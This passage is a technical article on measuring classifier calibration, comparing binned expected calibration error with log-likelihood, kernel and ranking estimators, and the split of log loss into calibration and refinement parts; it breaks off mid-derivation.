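# Log-likelihood as a proxy for calibration error when the choice of bins is arbitrary

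## Predicted probabilities, calibration and log-likelihood

Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather service is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days that the service gave a 70% chance of rain. The usual measure of calibration in machine learning, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, and its value depends on how the bins are chosen. The log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, needs no bins, but it is affected by more than calibration.

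### What calibration asks of a model

A probabilistic classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (an email, say) and returns a number between 0 and 1, its predicted probability of some yes-or-no event ("this email is spam"). The label $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For each value $s$ that the classifier can return, the event has some true frequency among all the cases that get that value:

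$$c(s) = P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = s)$$

The function $c$ is the classifier's calibration map. Perfect calibration means that $c(s) = s$ for every $s$ the classifier returns.

Calibration is a condition on groups of cases, so a single forecast cannot pass or fail it. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office, which explains to the public that a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, and that judging it requires "a long run of days".

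Perfect calibration also doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. Suppose it rains on 42% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 42% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 42% of the days with that forecast. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, called such a forecaster well calibrated but "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). A forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is also perfectly calibrated. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, put these two at opposite ends of the class of well-calibrated experts. They differ in refinement, which is roughly how well the predictions separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it doesn't.

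### Measuring the gap with bins

For a classifier that is not perfectly calibrated, the natural measure is the average distance between what it predicts and what happens. This is the absolute calibration error:

$$E\,\big|\,c(f(X)) - f(X)\,\big|$$

If a classifier predicts 0.8 for half of all cases and 0.3 for the other half, and the true frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, its absolute calibration error is 0.05.

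The trouble is that nobody knows $c$. Most classifiers return values on a continuous scale, so in a finite test set almost every prediction is unique. It has one label beside it, and one label is a poor estimate of a frequency. The common remedy is to pool predictions that are close together. Split the interval from 0 to 1 into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$; in each bin take the mean prediction $\bar{s}_m$ and the observed frequency of the event $\bar{y}_m$; then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ cases:

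$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m\big|$$

This is the binned calibration error. The name "expected calibration error" causes some confusion because writers use it for two different things. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) use it for the true calibration error and call the estimate "Binning ECE", whereas Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to read the E as "estimated".

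In 1920 the meteorologist Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts, which Silva Filho and colleagues reprint. I use it here to show the arithmetic. The last column below is calculated as if every forecast were at the centre of its bin.

| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% | +3 |
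| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% | −2 |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% | −2 |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% | +8 |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% | +7 |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% | +8 |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% | +11 |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% | +15 |
| 90% and over | 1 | 1 | 100% | +5 |

Weighting the gaps by the number of forecasts gives a binned calibration error of 0.049. Merging neighbouring bins into five also gives 0.049. With only two bins, split at 50%, the error drops to 0.032, even though the forecasts are the same. Some forecasts below 50% were too high and others too low, and those errors cancel inside one wide bin. Silva Filho and colleagues call the choice of ten equal bins "somewhat arbitrary", which seems fair.

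Besides the number of bins, the analyst must choose where to put their edges. Equal-width bins cut the scale at regular steps, as Hallenbeck did. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of predictions, so they are narrower where predictions are dense. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, argued for equal-mass bins because language models of the time put most of their predictions near 0 or 1, which left equal-width bins in the middle almost empty and their frequencies very noisy. In a bin of 1,000 predictions, the observed frequency has a standard error of at most 0.016, but the analyst still has to choose the bin size. Nguyen and O'Connor called the fair choice of bin size a "major unsolved issue", because bins that are too large make calibration look better than it is and bins that are too small make it look worse.

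A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the mean prediction. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the event happened more often than predicted, as with most of Hallenbeck's forecasts.

With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in more than one way. The strictest definition covers the whole list of probabilities. Among flowers to which a model gives 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica, the three species should occur in those proportions. Hardly anyone measures this, because whole lists of probabilities need so many bins that most would be empty. Researchers usually reduce the problem to a binary one. They keep only the top predicted class, treat its probability as the model's confidence, and set the label to 1 if that class was correct. A less common method is to compute a binary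 calibration error for each class and average them. The two methods give different numbers for the same model. In a toy example of 30 predictions over three classes, with five equal-width bins, Silva Filho and colleagues get 0.212 for the top class and 0.179 for the average over classes.

### Log-likelihood and log loss

The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the labels that occurred:

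$$\text{log-likelihood} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the true label in case $i$. A higher log-likelihood is better, and the best possible value is 0. The log loss, also known as negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is the same number with the sign reversed, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on the first day, 40% on the second and 20% on the third. It rains on the first and third days but not the second. The forecaster gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which have logarithms of −0.105, −0.511 and −1.609. The log-likelihood is the average of these logarithms, −0.742, so the log loss is 0.742 nats per label. A forecast of 50% every day would have had a slightly better loss of 0.693. Most of the loss comes from the third forecast.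 If that forecast had been 1%, its term would have been 4.6, and if it had been 0%, the loss would have been infinite.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the true chance of rain is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected log loss is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. When the true chance is 70%, the expected log loss is 0.611 nats for a forecast of 70% and 0.765 nats for a forecast of 90%. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and label, is also a proper scoring rule. It is 0.27 for the three forecasts above.

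Binned calibration error does not reward honesty in this way, and Hallenbeck's table shows how far apart the two kinds of measure can be. Rain fell on 52 of the 123 days, or 42%. A rival who knew that figure and gave it every day would have a binned calibration error of exactly 0, against 0.049 for the real forecasts. On log loss the order reverses: the real forecasts score 0.571 and the constant forecast scores 0.681. Log loss gives credit for telling wet days from dry ones, and a constant forecast earns none of that credit. (Log loss in fact splits exactly into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to poor separation.)

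Another difference is that, with many classes, log loss depends on the probability of the true class, whatever its rank, while the usual binned error uses only the top class. Suppose a model gives the top class 50% and the true class, in second place, 30%. The binned error counts one miss at 50% confidence. If the true class had received 49% instead, the binned error would count the same miss, but the log loss would fall from 1.20 to 0.71.

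Post-processing means applying a fixed function to a model's predicted probabilities. Recalibration is post-processing with a function fitted on held-out data to make the predictions match observed frequencies. Many recalibration methods work on logits, the unbounded scores that a neural network converts into probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number, the temperature. At a temperature of 2, a predicted probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Temperature scaling doesn't change which class has the highest probability, so it doesn't change the model's accuracy.

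### How binned error became the default

Weather forecasters were checking their probabilities long before machine learning existed. The two standard proper scoring rules are the quadratic, which Brier proposed in 1950, and the logarithmic, which Good proposed in 1952. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported on programmes in the United States in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures, and concluded that they could do so reliably. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid gave the definition of calibration that most people now learn, which is that 30% of the events to which a forecaster gives a probability of 30% should occur in the long run. DeGroot and Fienberg's work on refinement, from the same years, already treated calibration as only one component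 of a good forecast.

The binned error in its present form is much more recent. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, named the expected calibration error and defined it for yes-or-no labels, with ten bins. Later work usually cites their 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which has the same definition and also uses ten bins in its experiments. Both papers present ten only as a setting.

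Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied the measure to deep image and text classifiers and made it popular. They used only the top class and equal-width bins, and reported their main results with 15 bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that the 2015 definition left open both the binning and the treatment of many classes, so the 2017 paper in effect settled them. They write that by 2019 the measure was the default in industry and research.

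Researchers well outside machine learning also use 15 bins. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, which evaluates models that trace engineered DNA to its laboratory of origin, follows Guo and colleagues, including in the number of bins. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* keeps the 15 but makes them equal-mass, and adds measures without bins because the binned error depends on the binning. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), however, reports its main results with 10 equal-width bins and uses 15 as a check. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still describes the binned error as the measure that scientific publications commonly report.

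### Can a number without bins stand in?

The effect of the choice of bins varies from case to case. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recomputes the error of one model's published confidence scores under five binning rules and gets values from 0.133, with 5 equal-width bins, to 0.156, with 20, a difference of about a sixth. The original scores and two recalibrated versions ranked in the same order under all five rules, so the choice of bins changed the estimate of the model's calibration error but not this comparison.

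Log loss requires no choice of bins, and people who work on calibration already use it. Guo and colleagues fit the temperature by minimising log loss, though they evaluate the result mainly by binned error. They also write that log loss can "indirectly measure model calibration". Nixon and colleagues object that proper scoring rules do not measure calibration directly, and that models trained on them are often miscalibrated. The rain forecasts support at least the first point, since the forecaster with the better log loss has the larger calibration error.

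Whether log-likelihood, which needs no bins, can stand in for binned calibration error is partly a mathematical question. The answer depends on what binned error converges to as data grow, what log loss contains besides miscalibration, and under what conditions a higher likelihood guarantees better calibration. Tests on artificial data, where the experimenter knows the true calibration error, can check each measure against it. Experiments on trained classifiers show how often the two measures disagree on real models. The practices of people who evaluate language models and human forecasters show which measure they trust, and for what.

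## Mathematical results on binned calibration error

The bin-size problem that Nguyen and O'Connor raised comes from two opposite errors. Wide bins make the binned error too low because calibration gaps of opposite sign cancel within them, and narrow bins make it too high because the labels vary randomly.

### Cancellation inside a bin

Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts. It predicts 0.65 for 500 cases, and the event happens in 75% of them. It predicts 0.75 for the other 500, and the event happens in 65% of those. Each forecast differs from its group's observed frequency by 0.10, so the absolute calibration error is 0.10. With five equal-width bins, all the forecasts land in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, where the mean prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.70, so the binned error is 0. With ten bins, an edge at 0.7 separates the two groups, and the binned error is 0.10.

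This model is odd because it gives the higher probability to the group where the event is rarer, but errors can also cancel when a model ranks the groups correctly. If the forecasts were 0.61 and 0.79 and the true frequencies were 66% and 74%, every forecast would be off by 0.05, yet the calibration error computed with five bins would still be 0.

With unlimited data, cancellation can only lower the binned error. Write $S = f(X)$ for the prediction and $g(S) = c(S) - S$ for the gap between the calibration map and the prediction. As the data grow, the difference between the observed frequency and the mean prediction in bin $B_m$ converges to the average gap in that bin, $E[g(S) \mid S \in B_m]$. The absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values, so

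$$\sum_m P(S \in B_m)\,\big|E[g(S) \mid S \in B_m]\big| \;\le\; \sum_m P(S \in B_m)\,E\big[|g(S)| \,\big|\, S \in B_m\big] = E|g(S)|$$

The left side is the binned error in the population, and the right side is the absolute calibration error. They are equal only if no bin contains gaps of opposite sign. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved this inequality and the matching one for squared gaps in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. Their proof also implies that splitting existing bins can never lower the population value. Increasing the number of equal-width bins can lower it, however, because the new bins may not be subdivisions of the old ones. In the first example, the binned error is the full 0.10 with three equal-width bins, because they have an edge at 0.667, but zero with five.

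Binned error can fall far short of the true error. For any bins fixed in advance, Kumar and colleagues construct a case where the population binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. All the predictions lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens for the lower predictions and never for the higher ones, in proportions that make the average prediction equal the event's frequency.

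They also looked for the effect in an image classifier, a VGG16 network tested on 25,000 ImageNet images after Platt scaling (recalibration that fits an S-shaped curve to the model's scores). The root-mean-square version of the binned error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. The same test on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, using absolute gaps, was inconclusive. Cancellation would produce a rise like the one on ImageNet, but so could noise, which also grows with the number of bins.

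### Noise makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated

Take a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions all lie near $p$, and sort $n$ test cases into $B$ equal-mass bins. Each bin holds $n/B$ cases. The observed frequency in a bin differs from the mean prediction only by chance, with a mean difference of zero and a variance of $p(1-p)$ divided by $n/B$. The difference is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The expected binned error is therefore about

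$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2Bp(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

The true calibration error is zero, so all of this is noise. For $p = 0.7$ the formula gives these values:

| Bins | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 15 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.012 |

Binned errors from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 cases will usually have a higher binned error than a model with a true calibration error of 0.02 tested on 100,000 cases.

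The same calculation changes how we should interpret the binned error of Hallenbeck's rain forecasts, which was 0.049 with nine bins. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster had issued the same 123 forecasts, and the days were independent, the expected binned error would have been about 0.086. The actual error was lower, so it is not evidence of miscalibration.

If the analyst adds bins at the same rate as data, so that the number of cases per bin stays bounded, the expected binned error of a perfectly calibrated model stays above some positive number however large the test set grows. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) call this a "noise floor" in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*. With ten cases per bin, the formula gives 0.116 at any $n$.

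The bias that noise adds to squared gaps can be subtracted. If the true gap in a bin is $g$ and the noise has variance $v$, the expected squared gap is $g^2 + v$, and $v$ can be estimated from the data. Kumar and colleagues analyse a correction of this kind, which comes from meteorology. They show that, for a model with $B$ distinct outputs, the number of cases required grows with $\sqrt{B}$ for the corrected estimator and with $B$ for the plain one. The bias is harder to remove from absolute gaps because its size depends on the unknown $g$. Noise barely changes the average of $|g + \text{noise}|$ when $g$ is large, and inflates it most when $g$ is near zero. The usual binned error uses absolute gaps, so it is least reliable for models that are nearly calibrated.

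In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) recalibrated an image classifier in several ways and tested each version for perfect calibration on 8,000 images. One version passed with a binned error of 1.84%, while another failed with a lower error of 1.57%. Noise on the order of a percentage point is normal with that many images and 15 bins, so ranking these versions by binned error means little.

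### The best number of bins

How many bins balance the two errors? Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, answered this for yes-or-no labels. Their analysis assumes that the predictions have a probability density, so that exact ties don't occur, and that the calibration map is Lipschitz: for some constant $L$, moving the prediction by $\delta$ moves the true frequency by at most $L\delta$. For $B$ equal-width bins, they prove that the expected distance between the binned estimate and the true calibration error is at most

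$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

The left term limits the damage from cancellation and shrinks as bins get narrower. The right term limits the noise and grows with $B$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$B = \left(\frac{2(1+L)^2}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/3} n^{1/3}$$

The best number of bins thus grows with the cube root of the sample size, and the error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. Equal-mass bins give the same rates. Hanada and Futami also get these rates when annotators sometimes give wrong labels, but the wrong labels generally add an error that a larger test set does not remove.

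Choosing the number of bins with this formula requires $L$, which is unknown. With 1,000 cases, the formula gives about 23 bins if $L = 1$ and about 70 if $L = 10$. The bound is useful as a guide to how the error scales, but it is too loose to make a good error bar. For a calibrated model with predictions near 0.7, the noise term is about three times the actual noise, and with $L = 1$ the whole bound is 0.27 even at the best number of bins.

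Binning also can't take full advantage of a calibration map that is smoother than Futami and Fujisawa assume. Other methods can then converge faster, but replacing each prediction with its bin's average introduces an error of order $1/B$, which keeps Futami and Fujisawa's bound for binning at the $n^{-1/3}$ rate. Their results also imply that the binned estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average, because cancellation lowers the estimate while noise raises it, and the analyst can't tell which effect is larger.

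The best number of bins also depends on the purpose. Lee and colleagues wanted to detect miscalibration rather than measure it, and for yes-or-no labels their theory gives about $n^{2/(4s+1)}$ bins, where $n$ is the number of cases and $s$ describes the smoothness of the gap between the calibration map and the prediction. With 10,000 cases, that means 39 bins if $s = 1$ (the Lipschitz case) and 464 if $s = 0.5$. Since $s$ is unknown, their test tries several numbers of bins and rejects calibration if any of them reveals a problem. They criticise the habit of using 15 bins for every model and dataset, and their results seem to leave no theoretical defence of it.

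### Why calibration error jumps

Even without binning, a small change in a model's predictions can cause a large change in its calibration error. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with two equally common kinds of case. The event never happens for kind $a$ and always happens for kind $b$. A model that predicts 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated. If it instead predicts 0.49 for $a$ and 0.51 for $b$, the gap between the prediction and the observed frequency is 0.49 for both kinds. Shifting the predictions by 0.01 therefore raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.49, and a smaller shift would raise it even closer to 0.5.

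The jump happens because the calibration map groups cases by their exact prediction. While all the predictions are 0.5, the two kinds of case form one group and their errors cancel, but any difference between the predictions, however small, splits the group. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both of the shifted model's predictions fall in the middle bin and its binned error is 0. With an even number, a bin edge at 0.5 separates them and the error is 0.49. Log loss does not jump here. It falls from 0.693 to 0.673 as the model becomes slightly more informative.

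Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example this distance is at most 0.01, because moving every prediction back to 0.5 is enough. The distance is hard to compute, and Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that no finite sample is enough to determine it, so theorists work with approximations such as the smooth calibration error. For binned estimates, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin edges by a common random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance. With ten bins this adds 0.1, which is large for a model whose error may be 0.02.

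*T-Cal* and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* both treat neural networks as models whose predictions vary continuously, a setting where splits like the one in the two-point example can occur. But *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), which works out exactly where calibration error is discontinuous, found that a smoothed version and the ordinary binned error nearly agreed on standard image classifiers. The possibility of such jumps is therefore little evidence of how often they cause problems in real models.

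### No estimator works for every model

A better estimator than binning cannot remove the problem completely. Suppose a model's predictions are all different and very close to 0.5. In one case, the event has a true chance of one half at every prediction, so the model is essentially calibrated and the average squared gap between prediction and true chance is about 0. In another case, the scale around 0.5 is divided into extremely thin stripes. The event always happens in a random half of the stripes and never happens in the rest, so the average squared gap is about 0.25. If the stripes are so thin that no two test cases share one, the labels look like independent coin flips in both cases. Any estimator must therefore be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

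*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states the general result, adapting a theorem from a 2024 work by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose a model's possible predictions include some interval around a value $c$. Then for any estimator of the average squared gap and any sample size, there are data distributions for which the estimator's expected value differs from the true value by an amount arbitrarily close to $c(1-c)/2$. At $c = 0.5$ this is 0.125, the same as in the striped world. No *uniformly* consistent estimator therefore exists, meaning that no sample size is large enough for all distributions at once.

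Assuming that the calibration map is continuous doesn't help, since the stripes can have slightly blurred edges. Lee and colleagues proved that under this assumption alone, a test that wrongly rejects 5% of calibrated models will, in the worst case, miss a calibration error of 0.1 at least 95% of the time, at any sample size. This is no better than flagging 5% of models at random. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call the expected calibration error "not testable".

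The word "uniformly" matters, however, because estimates for a single fixed model can converge to the true error as data accumulate. Chatterjee and Barber prove that their estimate does. But without further assumptions, the analyst can't know whether 10,000 cases are enough.

Mild assumptions are enough to avoid this problem. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on the absolute calibration error that hold with a chosen probability at any sample size, provided that the calibration map has limited total variation (the sum of all its rises and falls). If higher predictions always mean a higher true frequency, the total variation is at most 1. It is natural to expect this of a trained classifier, and it rules out the stripes, but no finite sample can confirm it. The paper's other method needs no such assumption because it changes the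 model, adding a little random noise to each prediction, which blurs any stripes. With noise of width $h$, the slope of the new calibration map is at most $1/(2h)$, or 50 for a width of 0.01. In the paper's experiments, the noise hardly affected the classifiers' performance.

### Kernels, running sums and rankings

The most popular replacement for bins is a kernel, a weighting function that decreases with distance. To estimate the gap at a prediction of 0.65, a kernel estimator averages over all the cases and gives the most weight to those with predictions near 0.65. This removes the bin edges, but someone must still choose the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights decrease. Opposite gaps cancel under a wide bandwidth just as they do in wide bins, and a narrow bandwidth makes the estimate noisy.

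Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, smooth the differences between labels and predictions with a Gaussian kernel and then average their absolute size. For the forecasts of 0.65 and 0.75, the result is 0.100 with a bandwidth of 0.01, 0.068 with 0.05 and 0.038 with 0.1. Their method sets the bandwidth equal to the resulting error, which here is about 0.060. This is well below the absolute calibration error of 0.10, but the method is meant to estimate the distance from calibration. That distance is at most 0.05, since predicting 0.70 for every case would be perfectly calibrated.

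An automatic rule for setting the bandwidth removes the analyst's choice only if the analyst uses it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, replaced the automatic bandwidth with a fixed 0.05 to allow comparison with earlier results that used bins of that width. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes other kernel measures with bandwidths of 0.08 and 0.01, which their designers chose by cross-validation and grid search. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) chooses the bandwidth by leave-one-out maximum likelihood. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) varied the bandwidth from 0.01 to 0.25 and found that the ranking of recalibration methods could change above about 0.1, much as it does with too few bins.

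Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid any such width. They sort the cases by prediction and keep a running sum of label minus prediction, divided by $n$:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,(y_i - s_i)$$

For a calibrated model, the sum stays near zero. Their measures include the largest absolute value of the sum and the difference between its highest and lowest points. In the 0.65/0.75 example, the sum climbs to 0.05 over the lower forecasts and returns to 0 over the higher ones, so both measures give 0.05, ignoring noise. With 1,000 cases near 0.7, noise alone would bring the largest absolute value to about 0.018, half the calibration error it produces with ten bins, and the analyst has no setting to adjust. Rossellini and colleagues propose a closely related measure over intervals of predictions and show that it can be estimated and is useful for decisions.

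A running sum, however, measures the largest accumulated error over any stretch of predictions, so a model whose gaps alternate quickly between positive and negative gets a low value even if every gap is large. Ciosek and colleagues add that such measures are better suited to testing for perfect calibration than to comparing two imperfect models, and that their values are hard to interpret.

Chatterjee and Barber keep the average squared gap as their target and estimate it from neighbours in the sorted list. Their measure, rankECE, multiplies each case's difference between label and prediction by that of the next case, adds up the products and divides by $n$:

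$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\,(y_i - s_i)(y_{i+1} - s_{i+1})$$

Two cases with the same prediction $s$ have independent labels, so the expected product of their differences between label and prediction is exactly $(c(s) - s)^2$. Squaring a single difference would add the variance of the label. Neighbours in a long list sorted by prediction have nearly the same prediction, so the identity holds approximately for them.

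The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most $(V + 1)/n$, where $V$ is the total variation of the gap between the calibration map and the prediction. Chatterjee and Barber illustrate the advantage with a model whose gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 over 25 cycles, so the true squared error is 0.04. Ten bins give at most 0.016 in the population, wherever their edges lie, while the expected value of rankECE with 10,000 cases is at least 0.038. The impossibility result still applies, and Chatterjee and Barber also construct gaps that oscillate faster as $n$ grows, for which rankECE stays near zero.

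In easier cases, rankECE is less precise than binning. Suppose there are 1,000 forecasts like those in the 0.65/0.75 example, spread out very slightly so that none are tied. The true squared error is 0.01, but the standard deviation of rankECE for a calibrated model with such forecasts is about 0.007, so the miscalibration would often be mistaken for chance. Ten equal-width bins show two gaps of 0.10, each about five times its standard error. Binning is more precise here because it averages 500 cases for each gap, while rankECE compares only two at a time.

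## How the log-likelihood splits into calibration and refinement

Binned errors, kernel estimates and rankECE are all attempts to measure how far the predictions lie from the calibration map. Log loss doesn't require estimating the map, but miscalibration always raises the loss, by an amount we can derive exactly in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the split

Start with the cases that all have the same prediction $s$. The event happens in a fraction $c$ of them, where $c$ is short for $c(s)$. The log loss of a case is $-\log s$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-s)$ if it doesn't, so the expected log loss among these cases is

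$$-c\log s-(1-c)\log(1-s)$$

The best single prediction for these cases would have been $c$. It would have given an expected log loss of

$$H(c)=-c\log c-(1-c)\log(1-c)$$

which is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $c$. Now add $H(c)$ to the expected log loss, subtract it again, and collect the logarithms:

$$-c\log s-(1-c)\log(1-s)=\left[c\log\frac{c}{s}+(1-c)\log\frac{1-c}{1-s}\right]+H(c)$$

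The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $c$ to $s$, written $\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,s)$. It is zero when $s=c$ and positive otherwise, which is why log loss is a proper scoring rule. Averaging over all the model's predictions $S=f(X)$ gives

$$E[\text{log loss}]=\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{KL}(c(S)\,\|\,S)\big]}_{\text{KL calibration error}}+\underbrace{E\big[H(c(S))\big]}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

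The KL calibration error is the extra loss from predicting $S$ when the true frequency is $c(S)$. The refinement loss is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the prediction is known. It is zero only if each value the model returns occurs with only one label. The identity holds for any calibration map, however rough.

The Brier score splits in the same way, with the squared gap in place of the divergence: $E[(S-Y)^2]=E[(S-c(S))^2]+E[c(S)(1-c(S))]$.

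Sanders found the split for the Brier score in 1963. Silva Filho and colleagues credit the general result for proper scoring rules to DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 work on comparing forecasters. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the decomposition from yes-or-no events to any finite number of classes. The name "KL calibration error" comes from *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2024).

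### The split in numbers

Here is the split for the 0.65/0.75 forecasts from the previous section:

| Prediction | True frequency | Log loss | Refinement loss | KL calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.5855 | 0.5623 | 0.0232 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.6722 | 0.6474 | 0.0247 |
| Average | | 0.6289 | 0.6049 | 0.0240 |

Miscalibration accounts for only 4% of the log loss, although every forecast is off by 0.10. Most of the loss arises because events with these frequencies are hard to predict, whatever the forecaster does.

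A constant forecast of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated and has a log loss of 0.6109, all of it refinement loss. Its calibration loss is 0.0240 lower than the original model's, but its refinement loss is 0.0060 higher because it doesn't separate the two groups. In this example, the better calibrated forecast also has the lower log loss.

The split shows why the result was the other way round for Hallenbeck's rain forecasts. If we treat the observed frequency in each row of his table as the true one, miscalibration contributes only 0.009 of the forecasts' loss of 0.571 nats. The constant forecast of 42% has no miscalibration, but its refinement loss is 0.681 nats, more than 0.1 higher than theirs.

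Refinement loss has two sources. In a toy example from Silva Filho and colleagues, with ten cases in three classes, a model's log loss of 1.12 splits into 0.29 for miscalibration and 0.83 for refinement. Of the refinement loss, 0.64 is unavoidable, because even the best possible model, which predicts the true class probabilities for every input, has that much log loss. The other 0.19 arises because the model gives identical predictions to inputs with different true probabilities. Recalibration can't fix this because it uses only the predictions.

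### Why log loss needs no bins, and what that costs

Log loss scores each label at its own prediction. The calibration map $c$ appears in the derivation, but computing log loss doesn't require estimating it, so there are no predictions to pool and no bin width to choose. The average log loss on a test set of any size is also an unbiased estimate of the model's true log loss.

*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, points out that a lower log loss can come from less miscalibration or better refinement, so we can't tell from the total alone whether a model is well calibrated.

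The same log loss can be almost entirely refinement loss or almost entirely calibration error, as the striped example from the previous section shows. All the predictions there are very close to 0.5, so the log loss is about 0.693 nats whatever the labels are. That loss is refinement loss if the labels are coin flips, and KL calibration error if the stripes decide the labels.

Log loss does put a lower bound on calibration error. Refinement loss can't exceed the entropy of the base rate, which is the log loss of the best constant forecast, so any log loss above that entropy must come from miscalibration. For the 0.65/0.75 forecasts, the KL calibration error must be at least 0.6289 − 0.6109 = 0.0180, which is three quarters of the true value. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, recommend dividing log loss by the entropy of the base rate because a ratio above 1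 means that the model is worse than the best constant forecast and that recalibration would help. The bound doesn't help with most trained classifiers, because they easily beat a constant forecast.

We can't compute the two parts directly from the test data if every prediction is unique. The observed frequency at each prediction is then just its label, 0 or 1, and the entropy at both values is zero. The estimated refinement loss is therefore zero, and the whole log loss appears to be miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos call this split "meaningless", with good reason. Popordanoska and colleagues note that estimating the refinement loss is essentially as hard as estimating the calibration error, because the total is easy to measure and subtracting either part from it gives the other.

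### Recalibration gain

There is a way to get at the KL calibration error without estimating $c$ bin by bin. Apply some function $g$ to the model's predictions. The cases with prediction $s$ now have prediction $g(s)$, but they are the same cases with the same true frequency $c(s)$. The derivation above works as before and gives

$$E[\text{log loss of } g(S)]=E\big[\mathrm{KL}(c(S)\,\|\,g(S))\big]+E\big[H(c(S))\big]$$

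The entropy term doesn't contain $g$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $g=c$. The lowest log loss that any function of the predictions can reach is therefore the refinement loss, and

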